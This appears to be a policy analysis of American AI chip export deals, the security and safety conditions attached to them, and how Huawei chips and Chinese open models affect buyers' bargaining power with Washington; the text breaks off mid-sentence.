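# Chinese AI chips, cloud services and open models as an alternative to American compute deals that carry safety conditions

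## American compute deals, their conditions and the Chinese alternative

In an American compute deal, US companies sell advanced AI chips to another country, or build data centres there that use them, with the US government's permission. Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of the leading chips, is the usual supplier. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have been the best-known buyers since 2025. American export law covers these chips wherever they go, so the US government can require recipients to accept obligations in return for access, a practice known as conditionality.

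Washington has so far used that power mostly to keep chips away from China. Some researchers propose that countries buying American chips should also take on duties that reduce severe harm from AI itself. Whether a buyer would agree depends partly on its outside option, meaning whatever it can get elsewhere if it turns down the deal. China supplies part of that option. Huawei, a Chinese telecoms and electronics company, makes a line of AI chips called Ascend. Chinese cloud companies rent out computing power abroad, and Chinese developers publish capable models that anyone can download.

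How much the Chinese alternative limits Washington is disputed. One view is that strict conditions would send buyers to China. Another is that China is so short of chips that the United States could ask for much more than it does. A third is that buyers have seen American supply stop at short notice and may want a second source whatever the conditions are. The United States is not known to have demanded safety duties from a partner state (a country other than China that buys or hosts American AI chips under US export rules) in any deal, so all the evidence is indirect.

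### Chips, memory and models

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, which is nearly all the computation an AI model needs. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and it answers a question by combining them with the numbers that represent the question.

Training builds a model from data. The model's parameters start out random. The chips run examples through the model, measure how wrong its output is, adjust every parameter slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months. Thousands of chips share the job and constantly exchange results, so the links between them matter nearly as much as the speed of each chip. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A single answer may use only a handful of chips, and an operator can add capacity a few machines at a time.

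The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that 10<sup>26</sup> training operations had become the standard threshold for extra government scrutiny of a model. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still the field's standard point of comparison, has a theoretical peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, reaching the threshold takes about 32,000 H100s three months. Most governments that want AI for their ministries or hospitals need only inference and perhaps some light retraining of an existing model.

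Analysts compare different chips by converting their computing power into a number of H100s, called H100-equivalents. The conversion is based on rated specifications, so a chip with half the rated speed of an H100 counts as half an H100. This is convenient but somewhat misleading, because it leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software. Two clusters with the same count can therefore do quite different amounts of useful work. American regulators use a related measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800.

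High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data, is the part that China is shortest of. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes to produce the next fragment of a word for one user. The H100's memory delivers about 3.35 terabytes a second, so the reading takes around 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The processor is therefore idle nearly all of the time. Operators recover much of the loss by answering many users in the same pass, but slow or scarce memory still limits what a fast processor can do. In December 2024 the United States placed HBM itself under export control, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs reported.

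An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The strongest ones now come from China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. A government that downloads such a model no longer depends on an American company for the model, but it still needs somewhere to run it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s.

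### How an export licence carries conditions

The US government's legal power to control chip exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules and decides on licence applications. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The rules also apply outside the United States. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, but American technology goes into designing and making them, so US law covers a shipment from Taiwan to the Gulf. It also covers a later resale to a third country or a transfer between companies inside the buyer's country.

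BIS can write conditions into a licence. For instance, it may permit a sale only to a named operator at a named site, or require the operator to keep records and report on its customers. An operator that breaks the conditions risks penalties and the refusal of its next order. The refusal probably matters more to a company building a data centre in phases. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, points out in a January 2026 memo that advanced chips have a short period of peak performance before the next generation arrives. Buyers therefore keep placing new orders, and each order gives Washington another chance to check how they have behaved.

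The US government can also set conditions outside individual licences. BIS can exempt a list of approved buyers from licensing and require companies to meet conditions to join the list and stay on it. The US and another government can also write obligations into an agreement that covers many separate sales.

### Safety obligations and security conditions

The conditions are of different kinds that are easy to confuse. Safety obligations are meant to reduce severe harm from AI itself. In Belfield's example, a company would have to give regulators a risk assessment before it began a frontier training run, perhaps as a structured case that the run is acceptably safe. The concern is what the finished model might do or help someone do, even if every chip stays where it should be.

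Security conditions are meant to keep chips and models out of unauthorised hands. A typical one requires a data-centre operator to check whether a customer has a Chinese parent company before renting it computing power. The check does not show whether the customer's model is dangerous.

The known deals contain security conditions. When the Commerce Department authorised chip sales to the Gulf companies G42 and Humain in November 2025, it made them contingent on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Middle East Institute urged it to publish. The institute wanted public standards on physical site security, cybersecurity and the leakage of technology to restricted countries, which are all security matters. The reporting requirements could in principle cover safety too, for example by requiring companies to disclose large training runs, but nothing public suggests that they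 do.

Some terms fit neither description. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) records an Emirati commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, which is a commercial term. A demand that a partner remove Chinese equipment from its networks would be partly a security condition and partly a demand to side against China. A government's acceptance of such a demand is weak evidence that it would accept outside testing of its models.

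The same mechanism can serve both safety and security purposes. Belfield's scheme includes regular usage reports from the largest data centres. An auditor who sees ten thousand chips working on a single job for two months has evidence that may point to an undeclared training run, a hidden Chinese tenant, or both. This overlap is one reason to think that safety obligations could be enforced through the reporting and auditing that security conditions already require.

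Belfield also describes what full safety conditionality would look like. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", states without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. He treats access to chips as the main incentive for joining. When he wrote in September 2024, he could describe frontier regulation as settled policy in Washington. Four months later, the outgoing Biden administration made chip access conditional worldwide, but its conditions concerned security rather than safety.

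### From the diffusion rule to the licensing rules of late 2026

That measure was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, which BIS published on January 15, 2025. It imposed a worldwide licence requirement on advanced chips and, according to a summary on the legal-news site JD Supra, another on the weights of closed models, which their developers do not publish. The weight controls applied to models above the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and exempted open-weight models.

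The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. China and other states under a US arms embargo could expect refusal. All other countries, including the Gulf states, India and most of Southeast Asia, formed a middle group. Each faced a national ceiling of 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule published terms for the whole group under which stronger security allowed more chips. A company could exceed the ceiling by becoming a validated end user, which required it to meet detailed standards for the physical, digital and personnel security of its data centres and keep its supply chain clear of Chinese equipment. American and allied cloud companies could win a standing authorisation to build worldwide if they kept no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. A government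 could raise its national ceiling by signing a technology security agreement with Washington.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), recalls protests from industry and from American partners, some of whom warned that buyers would turn to China. Because the administration gave way before any buyer had to choose, the withdrawal cannot show how buyers would have responded to the conditions.

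For the next eighteen months the worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS enforced it only for certain groups of countries and for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed state, wherever those companies operated. Guidance of May 31, 2026 restated that the requirement covered Chinese companies abroad. Beijing protested, though the lawyers Liu (2026) interviewed for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction.

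In July 2026 the United States allowed Emirati government agencies and approved companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026). Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, lists G42 and its affiliate Core42 among the approved companies, along with American firms such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 6, 2027 or apply again for approval. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence unless BIS approves them, which it decides case by case based on their compliance capabilities and track record.

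The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally removed the diffusion rule from the regulations and closed an increasingly important gap. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia chips could therefore rent them in a third country. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies from China or other arms-embargoed states with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to only about 760 H100s. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after the chips have arrived,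 and one that already served them has 90 days to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt.

The same rule added a licence requirement for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The position at the start of December 2026 is roughly this:

| Buyer | Licence for leading AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Any company with a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed state, wherever it operates | Yes |
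| A data centre anywhere that rents such companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of power | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia, Egypt and most other states in the missile-technology group | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for US-headquartered companies, subject to reporting |
| UAE government and approved companies in the UAE | No |
| Other companies in the UAE | Yes |
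| Most other countries | No |

The US government has its best opportunity to set conditions when a licence is required. By exempting the Emirati government, it gave up the chance to attach conditions to each shipment and can now only threaten to withdraw the exemption, a broader and less precise measure. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate inside the administration over chips for companies like G42. Malaysia, by contrast, had needed no licence in practice but now needs one, and BIS could in principle include any lawful term in it, including safety obligations.

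The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also begun to set conditions for governments. It warns that states tolerating evasion of the November rule may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. These conditions, too, all concern security.

The licensing power also covers models. In June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski report, the Commerce Department required Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Buyers in allied countries had no warning, and some will have come to doubt the reliability of American supply more broadly.

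### What a buyer will put up with

The basic bargaining logic fits in one line. Let *A* be what the American package is worth to the buyer, *p* its price and *b* the burden of the conditions. That burden includes delay, paperwork and intrusion as well as money. Let *C* be what the best alternative is worth after subtracting its own price and its own conditions. The buyer accepts as long as

*A* − *p* − *b* ≥ *C*,

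so the heaviest burden it will tolerate is *A* − *p* − *C*. The alternative need not be Chinese. It could be to wait a year, or to build less.

The burden of conditions a buyer will tolerate depends heavily on the type of project, as two hypothetical cases show. Values are in arbitrary units, net of price. In the first case, a state wants a very large campus for training and serving frontier models. The Middle East Institute estimates that a one-gigawatt campus takes about 500,000 chips. The American package is worth 100 to this buyer. China cannot supply nearly that many chips, so its offer is worth 4, and the buyer will tolerate a burden of up to 96. In the second case, a government wants a small cluster to run an open-weight model for its ministries. The American package is worth 10 and the Chinese one 8, so the buyer will tolerate a burden of only up to 2.

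If China's offer improves by one unit, the limit falls from 96 to 95 for the campus but halves for the cluster. A modest subsidy from Beijing could therefore remove most of Washington's room for conditions in small deals while barely affecting large ones. Washington can regain room by cutting the price or improving the package, since the buyer weighs these together with the conditions.

The buyer walks away at its limit of 96, but Washington may not get that much, because the buyer bargains too. Economic theory suggests that a poor alternative does not help the buyer in that bargaining. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), by Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky, analyses two parties who trade offers until they agree. If one of them can leave for an outside option, that option affects the outcome only when it is worth more than the party would get by staying.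 Otherwise the threat to leave is not credible and the other side can ignore it. Economists call this the outside option principle.

Suppose that each unit of burden on the buyer is worth one unit to Washington, and that the two are equally patient. Without any alternative, they would split the campus's value evenly, so the buyer would bear a burden of 50 and keep 50. An alternative worth 4, or even 40, would not change that split, because the buyer would still be better off with the 50. For the cluster, an even split would leave the buyer with 5, which is less than the 8 available from China. The buyer could therefore credibly threaten to buy from China, and Washington would have to cut the burden from 5 to 2 to keep the sale.

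Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested the principle in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). Pairs bargained over a sum of money that shrank with every round of delay, and one member of each pair could quit and take a fixed payment. An older rule of thumb predicted that this person would always receive the fixed payment plus half the remainder. The outside option principle predicted an even split unless the fixed payment was worth more than half the sum, in which case the person would receive only the amount of that payment. The results fitted the principle better.

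The theory should hold better in a laboratory than in diplomacy. The subjects knew the size of the payment, whereas Washington has to guess how good a Huawei cluster would be for a particular ministry, and a buyer has every reason to exaggerate. Even so, a bluff would help the buyer of the campus only if it persuaded American officials that the alternative was worth more than 50.

The 1986 paper contains a more serious qualification. The principle holds when the parties themselves decide whether to leave. If outside events may end the talks, such as a war or a change of policy in Washington, then what each side would be left with after a collapse does enter the bargain. In the limiting case, where that risk is the only thing that makes the parties hurry, they split what remains after subtracting the buyer's fallback:

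| | Large campus | Small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of American package | 100 | 10 |
| Worth of Chinese alternative | 4 | 8 |
| Heaviest burden the buyer would tolerate | 96 | 2 |
| Burden after equal bargaining, if only the parties can end the talks | 50 | 2 |
| Burden after equal bargaining, if outside events may end them | 48 | 1 |

A buyer that fears interruption therefore gains a little more from a Chinese fallback than the simple principle implies, but the gain for the campus is still small.

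The example so far assumes that the buyer chooses one supplier for everything, but real buyers can split their purchases. Imagine a state that wants both the campus and the cluster, and an American condition that lowers the value of each project by 3. The state will accept the condition on the campus, which is still worth 97, and buy the cluster from Huawei, because Huawei's is worth 8 and the American one is now worth 7. Washington keeps nearly all the business by value but loses any say over the part that went to China. If it insisted on all or nothing, the buyer would give in, because an entirely American supply is worth 104 and an entirely Chinese one is worth 12. But an exclusivity clause is also a demand for alignment against China, with political drawbacks that these numbers leave out. Splitting also makes more work for the buyer, because staff must learn two sets of software and engineers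 must adapt each model to both kinds of chip. Inference is easier to split off than training, since it does not require all the chips to work on a single job.

The seller's position matters as much as the buyer's. In the examples, Washington gained nothing from a sale except the conditions. Suppose instead that the campus is worth 30 to Washington even without conditions, because of chip revenue, foreign investment and a closer alliance. The two sides now have 130 units to share, so an even split gives each 65, and the burden on the buyer falls from 50 to 35. China's offer has not changed, yet the buyer's terms have improved by far more than a slightly better Ascend chip could have achieved. A threat to refuse the sale works only if the American government would rather lose the sale than go without the condition.

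American officials often sound eager to sell. In explaining the UAE's new status, the Federal Register notice cites Emirati investment of over $1 trillion in the United States and the country's role in the recent American campaign against Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announces new restrictions, also describes the country as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". But those restrictions require a licence for orders from Malaysia and Brazil, which could lead to the loss of those orders. Washington is evidently willing to risk a sale to prevent leakage to China. It has not yet had to decide whether to risk one over a missing risk assessment.

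## The view that strict conditions would send buyers to China

David Sacks, President Trump's top AI adviser in 2025, thought the Biden administration had already put far too many sales at risk. "To win the AI race, the Biden AI diffusion rule must go," he posted on May 8, 2025, according to *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. The government dropped the rule five days later. In June he attacked the older licensing rules that had held up most chip shipments to the Gulf since 2023. "We're basically going to push them into the arms of China," he said, according to techpartner.news' *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*. Tom's Hardware reported that he imagined Americans one day asking why Huawei was everywhere "when we used to have the market to ourselves".

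Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries under the diffusion rule's caps would turn to China for AI infrastructure. A spokesperson for the Commerce Department's export control bureau also criticized the rule, telling the news site MeriTalk that it was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler was more worried about Huawei. According to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives, he told lawmakers in June 2025 that Washington "shouldn't take too much comfort" in China's small output of advanced chips, because the Chinese had global ambitions.

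In his Middle East Institute memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) takes a milder position. He objects less to strict rules than to what he calls "regulatory fog". He expects that clear rules and firm delivery times would make emerging markets more likely to choose American technology over Chinese.

Many of the people who make this argument have a commercial interest in it. Microsoft rents out computing power abroad. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, lobbied the administration in person while his company gave officials a report on the threat from Huawei. The report put Huawei's 2025 sales at a million AI chips, according to The Wire China, which reviewed it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Congress that China could make only 200,000. Nvidia's immediate aim was permission to sell to China itself. It got that permission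 in December 2025, but months later Beijing was still keeping its chips out because it wanted China to have its own industry.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, saw the repeal of the diffusion rule as a response to pressure, especially from American companies eager to open foreign markets. But the law firm Steptoe notes that some AI companies supported the rule, while several prominent technology firms publicly criticised it. The sellers' commercial motive is a reason to check their figures, but their reasoning could still be right.

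### From a delayed licence to a Huawei customer

The argument starts with the cost of delay. Suppose the price of an hour of computing power falls by 30% a year as newer chips arrive. Chips that go into service six months late then earn about 16% less over an equally long working life, because they sell every hour at a later, lower price. A two-week delay costs less than 1.5%. How much an obligation matters to a commercial buyer therefore depends largely on whether the chips have to wait for it. Staff can write a risk assessment during construction, but an inspection that must come before shipment could take months.

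Trump announced the big Gulf deals in May 2025, but the Commerce Department did not authorise the first sales to G42 and Humain until November. Bloomberg reported in July that officials were still divided over the security implications and had not settled the conditions. Much of the wait therefore came from indecision in Washington, and publishing a list of strict conditions might have shortened it.

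Obligations can also offend a government that regards its data centres as sovereign territory. A ministry may refuse to let foreign inspectors see how it uses a model even if the visit would cost it nothing. Each new obligation adds to the delay or the offence, and eventually the buyer turns to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei.

In mid-2025 Huawei was offering a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to Bloomberg's sources. It also offered remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system built from the better 910C chips that it was reserving for Chinese customers. None of these offers had led to a final deal. Officials who wanted American sales approved quickly feared that Huawei would win customers with small deliveries and send larger ones later, much as it had built its foreign business in mobile networks. Other officials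 thought the small offers showed that Washington did not need to rush.

The fear of losing customers for good is based on the difficulty of moving software between chips. A chip needs software to turn a model's arithmetic into instructions it can carry out. Nvidia's platform for this is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN. Most engineers work in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each operation to a ready-made routine for the chip in use, so a simple model may need few changes to run on a different chip. Large models usually need more work, because engineers tune the slowest routines by hand and decide how to divide the model among many chips. If they change supplier, they have to redo much of this work and lose the benefit of what they learned about the old platform's faults. New customers also report bugs and contribute code, which makes the platform more attractive to others.

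In the earlier bargaining example, the American package for a small cluster was worth 10 to the ministry and the Chinese one 8. Suppose the ministry buys from Huawei, builds its systems on CANN and would now have to spend 3 to switch. When it expands, the American package is worth only 7 to it, so Washington could lose the sale even if it dropped every condition. If other customers have improved Huawei's software enough to make the Chinese package worth 9, the gap grows from 1 to 2.

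Lock-in also protects the incumbent supplier, which in most countries is Nvidia. A ministry that has built its systems on CUDA would get only 5 from moving to Huawei, after subtracting the switching cost of 3. It would accept a burden of up to 5 before leaving, compared with 2 for a ministry buying its first cluster. If Sacks is right about lock-in, Washington can ask more of its existing customers than of new ones. It could even win customers on easy terms and add safety obligations later, though a careful buyer would foresee this and ask for guarantees at the start.

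The lock-in is probably strongest for training, where thousands of chips must work together, and weakest for an office that only sends questions to a model over the internet. Chinese developers are also making the initial switch to Huawei easier. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that leading Chinese models already come optimised for domestic chips, so a ministry that wants one of those models would have less tuning to do.

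The last step in the argument is that the United States would lose influence. William Kimmitt, head of the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export promotion arm, has said he wants the world's next AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values". A country that runs on Huawei chips has no American licence to lose, so Washington could not threaten to revoke one to make it test its models or report accidents. This part of the argument bears most directly on safety. It is sound but incomplete, because keeping a customer improves safety only if Washington eventually asks for such measures.

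### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration acted on this reasoning with an executive order on July 23, 2025, which directed the Commerce Department to promote American AI abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology. The department launched the American AI Exports Program that October, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The program selects consortia of companies that offer foreign buyers everything they need in one package. American diplomats then present the packages as options to choose from.

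International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out what each package must contain. The rules turn largely on "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China:

| Part of the package | Main rule on origin |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, networks and cloud services | At least 51% American content by value, with case-by-case exceptions |
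| Data preparation, cybersecurity and applications | No supplier from, or controlled by, a country of concern |
| AI models | At least 51% American ownership, with an exception for some open-weight models |

Under that exception, an American company could deploy and support a French open-weight model, but no consortium may include a Chinese model. In exceptional cases, a buyer's own national company may supply the chips or models for its home market. Consortia also may not use subcontractors or local partners from a country of concern, so a buyer whose usual contractor is Chinese-owned would have to find another. A programme meant to make American technology easier to buy therefore also requires buyers to side against China.

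Applicants must also describe their cybersecurity measures and the American or comparable standards those measures meet. These are security conditions; the call does not require anyone to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities, report AI incidents or disclose large training runs.

A selected package may get help meeting foreign officials, faster review of its export licences and referrals to federal lenders. The government guarantees none of this, and it can still refuse the licences. Applicants must name their foreign competitors in each target market. The call favours markets where American diplomacy could sway a choice between American technology and that of a rival from a country of concern.

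Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline of June 30, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what his department had expected. Under the published timetable, even the last applicants should have had an answer in September, but the department did not name its first 33 consortia until November 16. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, in which the software company Salesforce offers AI agents on its own cloud platform. A second phase, due to open on November 30, lets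 companies apply for help with a single deal without offering the full range.

The fact that Chinese products are available is weak evidence that buyers would choose them. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that industry would have pursued anyway. To show that the programme keeps buyers away from China, the administration would need to identify customers who were seriously considering a Chinese offer, and it is too early to do that.

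### Which restrictions the argument covers

Sacks supported some restrictions. Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* that Sacks wanted to keep the best American chips out of China. He also accepted that allies buying American chips should comply with American security requirements, according to TechSpot's *US tech czar warns China is only two years behind*. He mainly objected to caps and to licensing that covered most of the world. Soliman also accepts security requirements, as long as buyers know what they are.

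The diffusion rule contained no safety obligations, and none of these critics was talking about them. Sacks would probably have disliked such obligations. Nextgov's *Trump's AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy that prioritizes U.S. proliferation* (2025) reported that in June 2025 he called for cutting ten times more regulations than the government adds, but he was talking about American innovation, not about what foreign buyers would refuse.

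The argument may be weaker for safety obligations than for the rules its proponents criticised, because a duty to report incidents does not limit how many chips a country can buy or when they arrive. It may be stronger for obligations that let outsiders examine what a government does with its models. A defence ministry could accept American rules about locks and customer checks but still refuse to show American evaluators its own systems.

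### What the view predicts

If strict terms send buyers to China, Chinese sales should rise where American terms are strict. The administration has just set up a test of its own theory by announcing the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries on the day it named the 33 consortia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the department skipped the usual notice and comment, so buyers there got little of the certainty that supporters of this view say they want. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in May 2025 that controls on some countries would push smuggling to others, perhaps in Asia or Latin America, and force further rounds of controls.

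Over the next two years, one could compare purchases from Huawei in Malaysia and Thailand with those in the Philippines, which needs no licence. The comparison would need to measure how purchases change after November 2026, because Washington tends to be strictest with countries that already have close commercial ties to China and might buy more from Huawei anyway.

Even a clean comparison of deliveries could mislead. A Thai firm that cannot get a licence may rent from an American cloud company in Thailand, which needs none, and never talk to Huawei. Huawei may also have too few chips to sell, in which case weak sales would be poor evidence of what buyers wanted. Buyers may also fear American penalties. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could break American law. It removed those words after Beijing protested, but its guidance still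 warns of possible penalties. Requests for Huawei's prices and bids in public tenders would therefore be better evidence than deliveries. Egypt, which needs a licence for American chips, weighed Huawei's in a 2026 tender, which is the kind of case to expect if the view is right.

Qatar's chip deal with the United States counts against the view that any demanding condition drives buyers away. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement of November 23 to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. In return, Qatar accepted controls on physical and remote access, customer checks and continuous monitoring by the export control bureau. But two thirds of the chips will go to data centres that American companies operate, so those companies will do much of the compliance work, and China could hardly have matched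 an order of that size. A small buyer with a usable Huawei offer would be a harder test, especially if Washington asked it to accept a safety obligation.

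## The view that China's chip shortage leaves Washington room to ask for more

China could hardly have matched Qatar's order because its own AI companies want more chips than its factories can make. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which Chris McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, compares Huawei's output with the 35,000 Nvidia chips that Washington planned to let the UAE buy in 2025. Even on a high estimate of Huawei's production, those chips had half the processing power of everything the company made that year. McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council, thinks Beijing is very unlikely to spare scarce chips for data centres abroad. In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he expected the shortage to get worse because demand for computing power was growing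 faster than Chinese production.

McGuire uses these figures to argue for keeping the controls on chip sales to China. He does not propose what other countries should have to accept, though other researchers have.

### From a shortage to a hard bargain

On this view, Washington can ask for more because Chinese developers already lack chips. DeepSeek, one of the best known, has repeatedly named computing power as its main constraint. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* points out that any chip Huawei sent to the Gulf would be one fewer for companies like DeepSeek. Beijing would have to hold back its own AI industry to supply a large data center campus abroad, so American negotiators can discount a buyer's threat to order one from Huawei. A partner that wants computing power on that scale must therefore accept American terms, unless it would rather go without the chips.

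Carnegie Endowment researchers Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) applied this reasoning to the UAE and Saudi Arabia in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*. They wrote that China could not meet its own demand, "let alone export at scale", which gave Washington "the leverage to drive a hard bargain". The Biden administration had similarly assumed that foreign governments would tolerate procedural hurdles to get superior American technology, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

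Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's second reason for confidence was that American AI companies were trying to buy every chip they could find, so they would buy any that the Gulf did not get. In the earlier example, the campus sale was worth 30 to Washington in itself, and the buyer's burden was 35. If American companies would have bought the same chips anyway, the foreign sale may be worth only 10, and the burden rises to 45.

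The Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology policy think tank, reports in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that demand for TSMC's most advanced production lines was three times their capacity in late 2025. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most leading AI chips. IFP was examining sales to China and did not propose conditions for anyone else, but the same scarcity makes it easier for Washington to refuse a sale to the Gulf. Limited electricity may weaken this point. The research firm SemiAnalysis defended the Gulf deals partly because the region could supply power that American data centres might lack. If chips would otherwise wait in a warehouse for a grid connection, a threat to sell them elsewhere is not very credible.

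### Where the argument is weaker

China can still export chips during a shortage, though doing so leaves fewer for use at home. A thousand chips would be 0.25% of McGuire's middle estimate of 400,000 for Huawei in 2025. Beijing could easily spare that many for a ministry it wanted good relations with. The shortage therefore does little to weaken the bargaining position of a buyer that wants only a small cluster.

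Even a buyer with no Chinese offer can refuse American conditions, because it can build less or invest elsewhere. By mid-2026 MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, had increased its investment in a Paris data centre used by the French developer Mistral, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Saudi officials had begun to talk more about applying AI than about training new models. A government that comes to want less computing power will also accept fewer conditions, regardless of what Huawei can deliver.

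The shortage also depends partly on what the United States sells to China. Nvidia is now allowed to sell the H200 there, a more capable version of the H100. McGuire warned that such sales could let Chinese companies build data centres around the world, using either the H200s or Huawei chips that they no longer needed at home. IFP estimated that the terms would allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times as much computing power as China could produce itself in 2026. Washington cannot count on Beijing to block these imports. An administration that wanted to use chips to win safety obligations from the Gulf would therefore have one more reason not to sell them to China.

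Supporters of the view also disagree about timing. McGuire expects the American lead to grow, in which case Washington can wait. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, thought American leverage was probably the greatest it would be for years, which is a reason to ask now. They put the working life of an AI chip at three to five years. The strength of Washington's threat to refuse later orders will depend on what China can offer when the chips need replacing. If Huawei can export in volume by 2030, a government that accepted a safety obligation in 2026 could replace its first chips with Chinese ones and drop the obligation.

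### What Washington would ask for

Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, calls the use of chips as a bargaining tool a "strategy of leverage". Its supporters have different goals. He names two who want to spread rules on AI safety and security: Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI. Most of the others want safeguards against leaks to China, or want partners to loosen their ties with it. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, for example, suggests making Gulf governments replace Chinese cloud services, such as the Tencent service behind an Emirati government platform. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) is more cautious, recommending that the US promote its computing power abroad with security safeguards and warning that too much restriction could encourage rival supply chains.

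| Who | What partner states would do | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Cut companies' Chinese ownership ties, remove Chinese equipment, secure data centres, report where chips are | Security; alignment against China |
| Lawfare | Limit investment in Chinese chip and AI companies, replace Chinese cloud services | Alignment against China |
| CNAS | Protect data centres and stay behind the United States in computing power | Mainly security |
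| Heim and O'Keefe, as Winter-Levy describes their position | Report AI incidents, set up safety institutes, check data-centre customers, protect model weights | Safety and security |
| Belfield | Regulate frontier AI to a standard that an international agency certifies | Mainly safety |

These people agree that the United States can ask for more, but not all of them can be counted as supporters of safety conditions. Lawfare's list of demands, for example, does not include testing models.

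### Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement

O'Keefe has worked out what a bargain over safety might contain. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes an agreement among the United States, its allies and most other states willing to join. Members would make three commitments:

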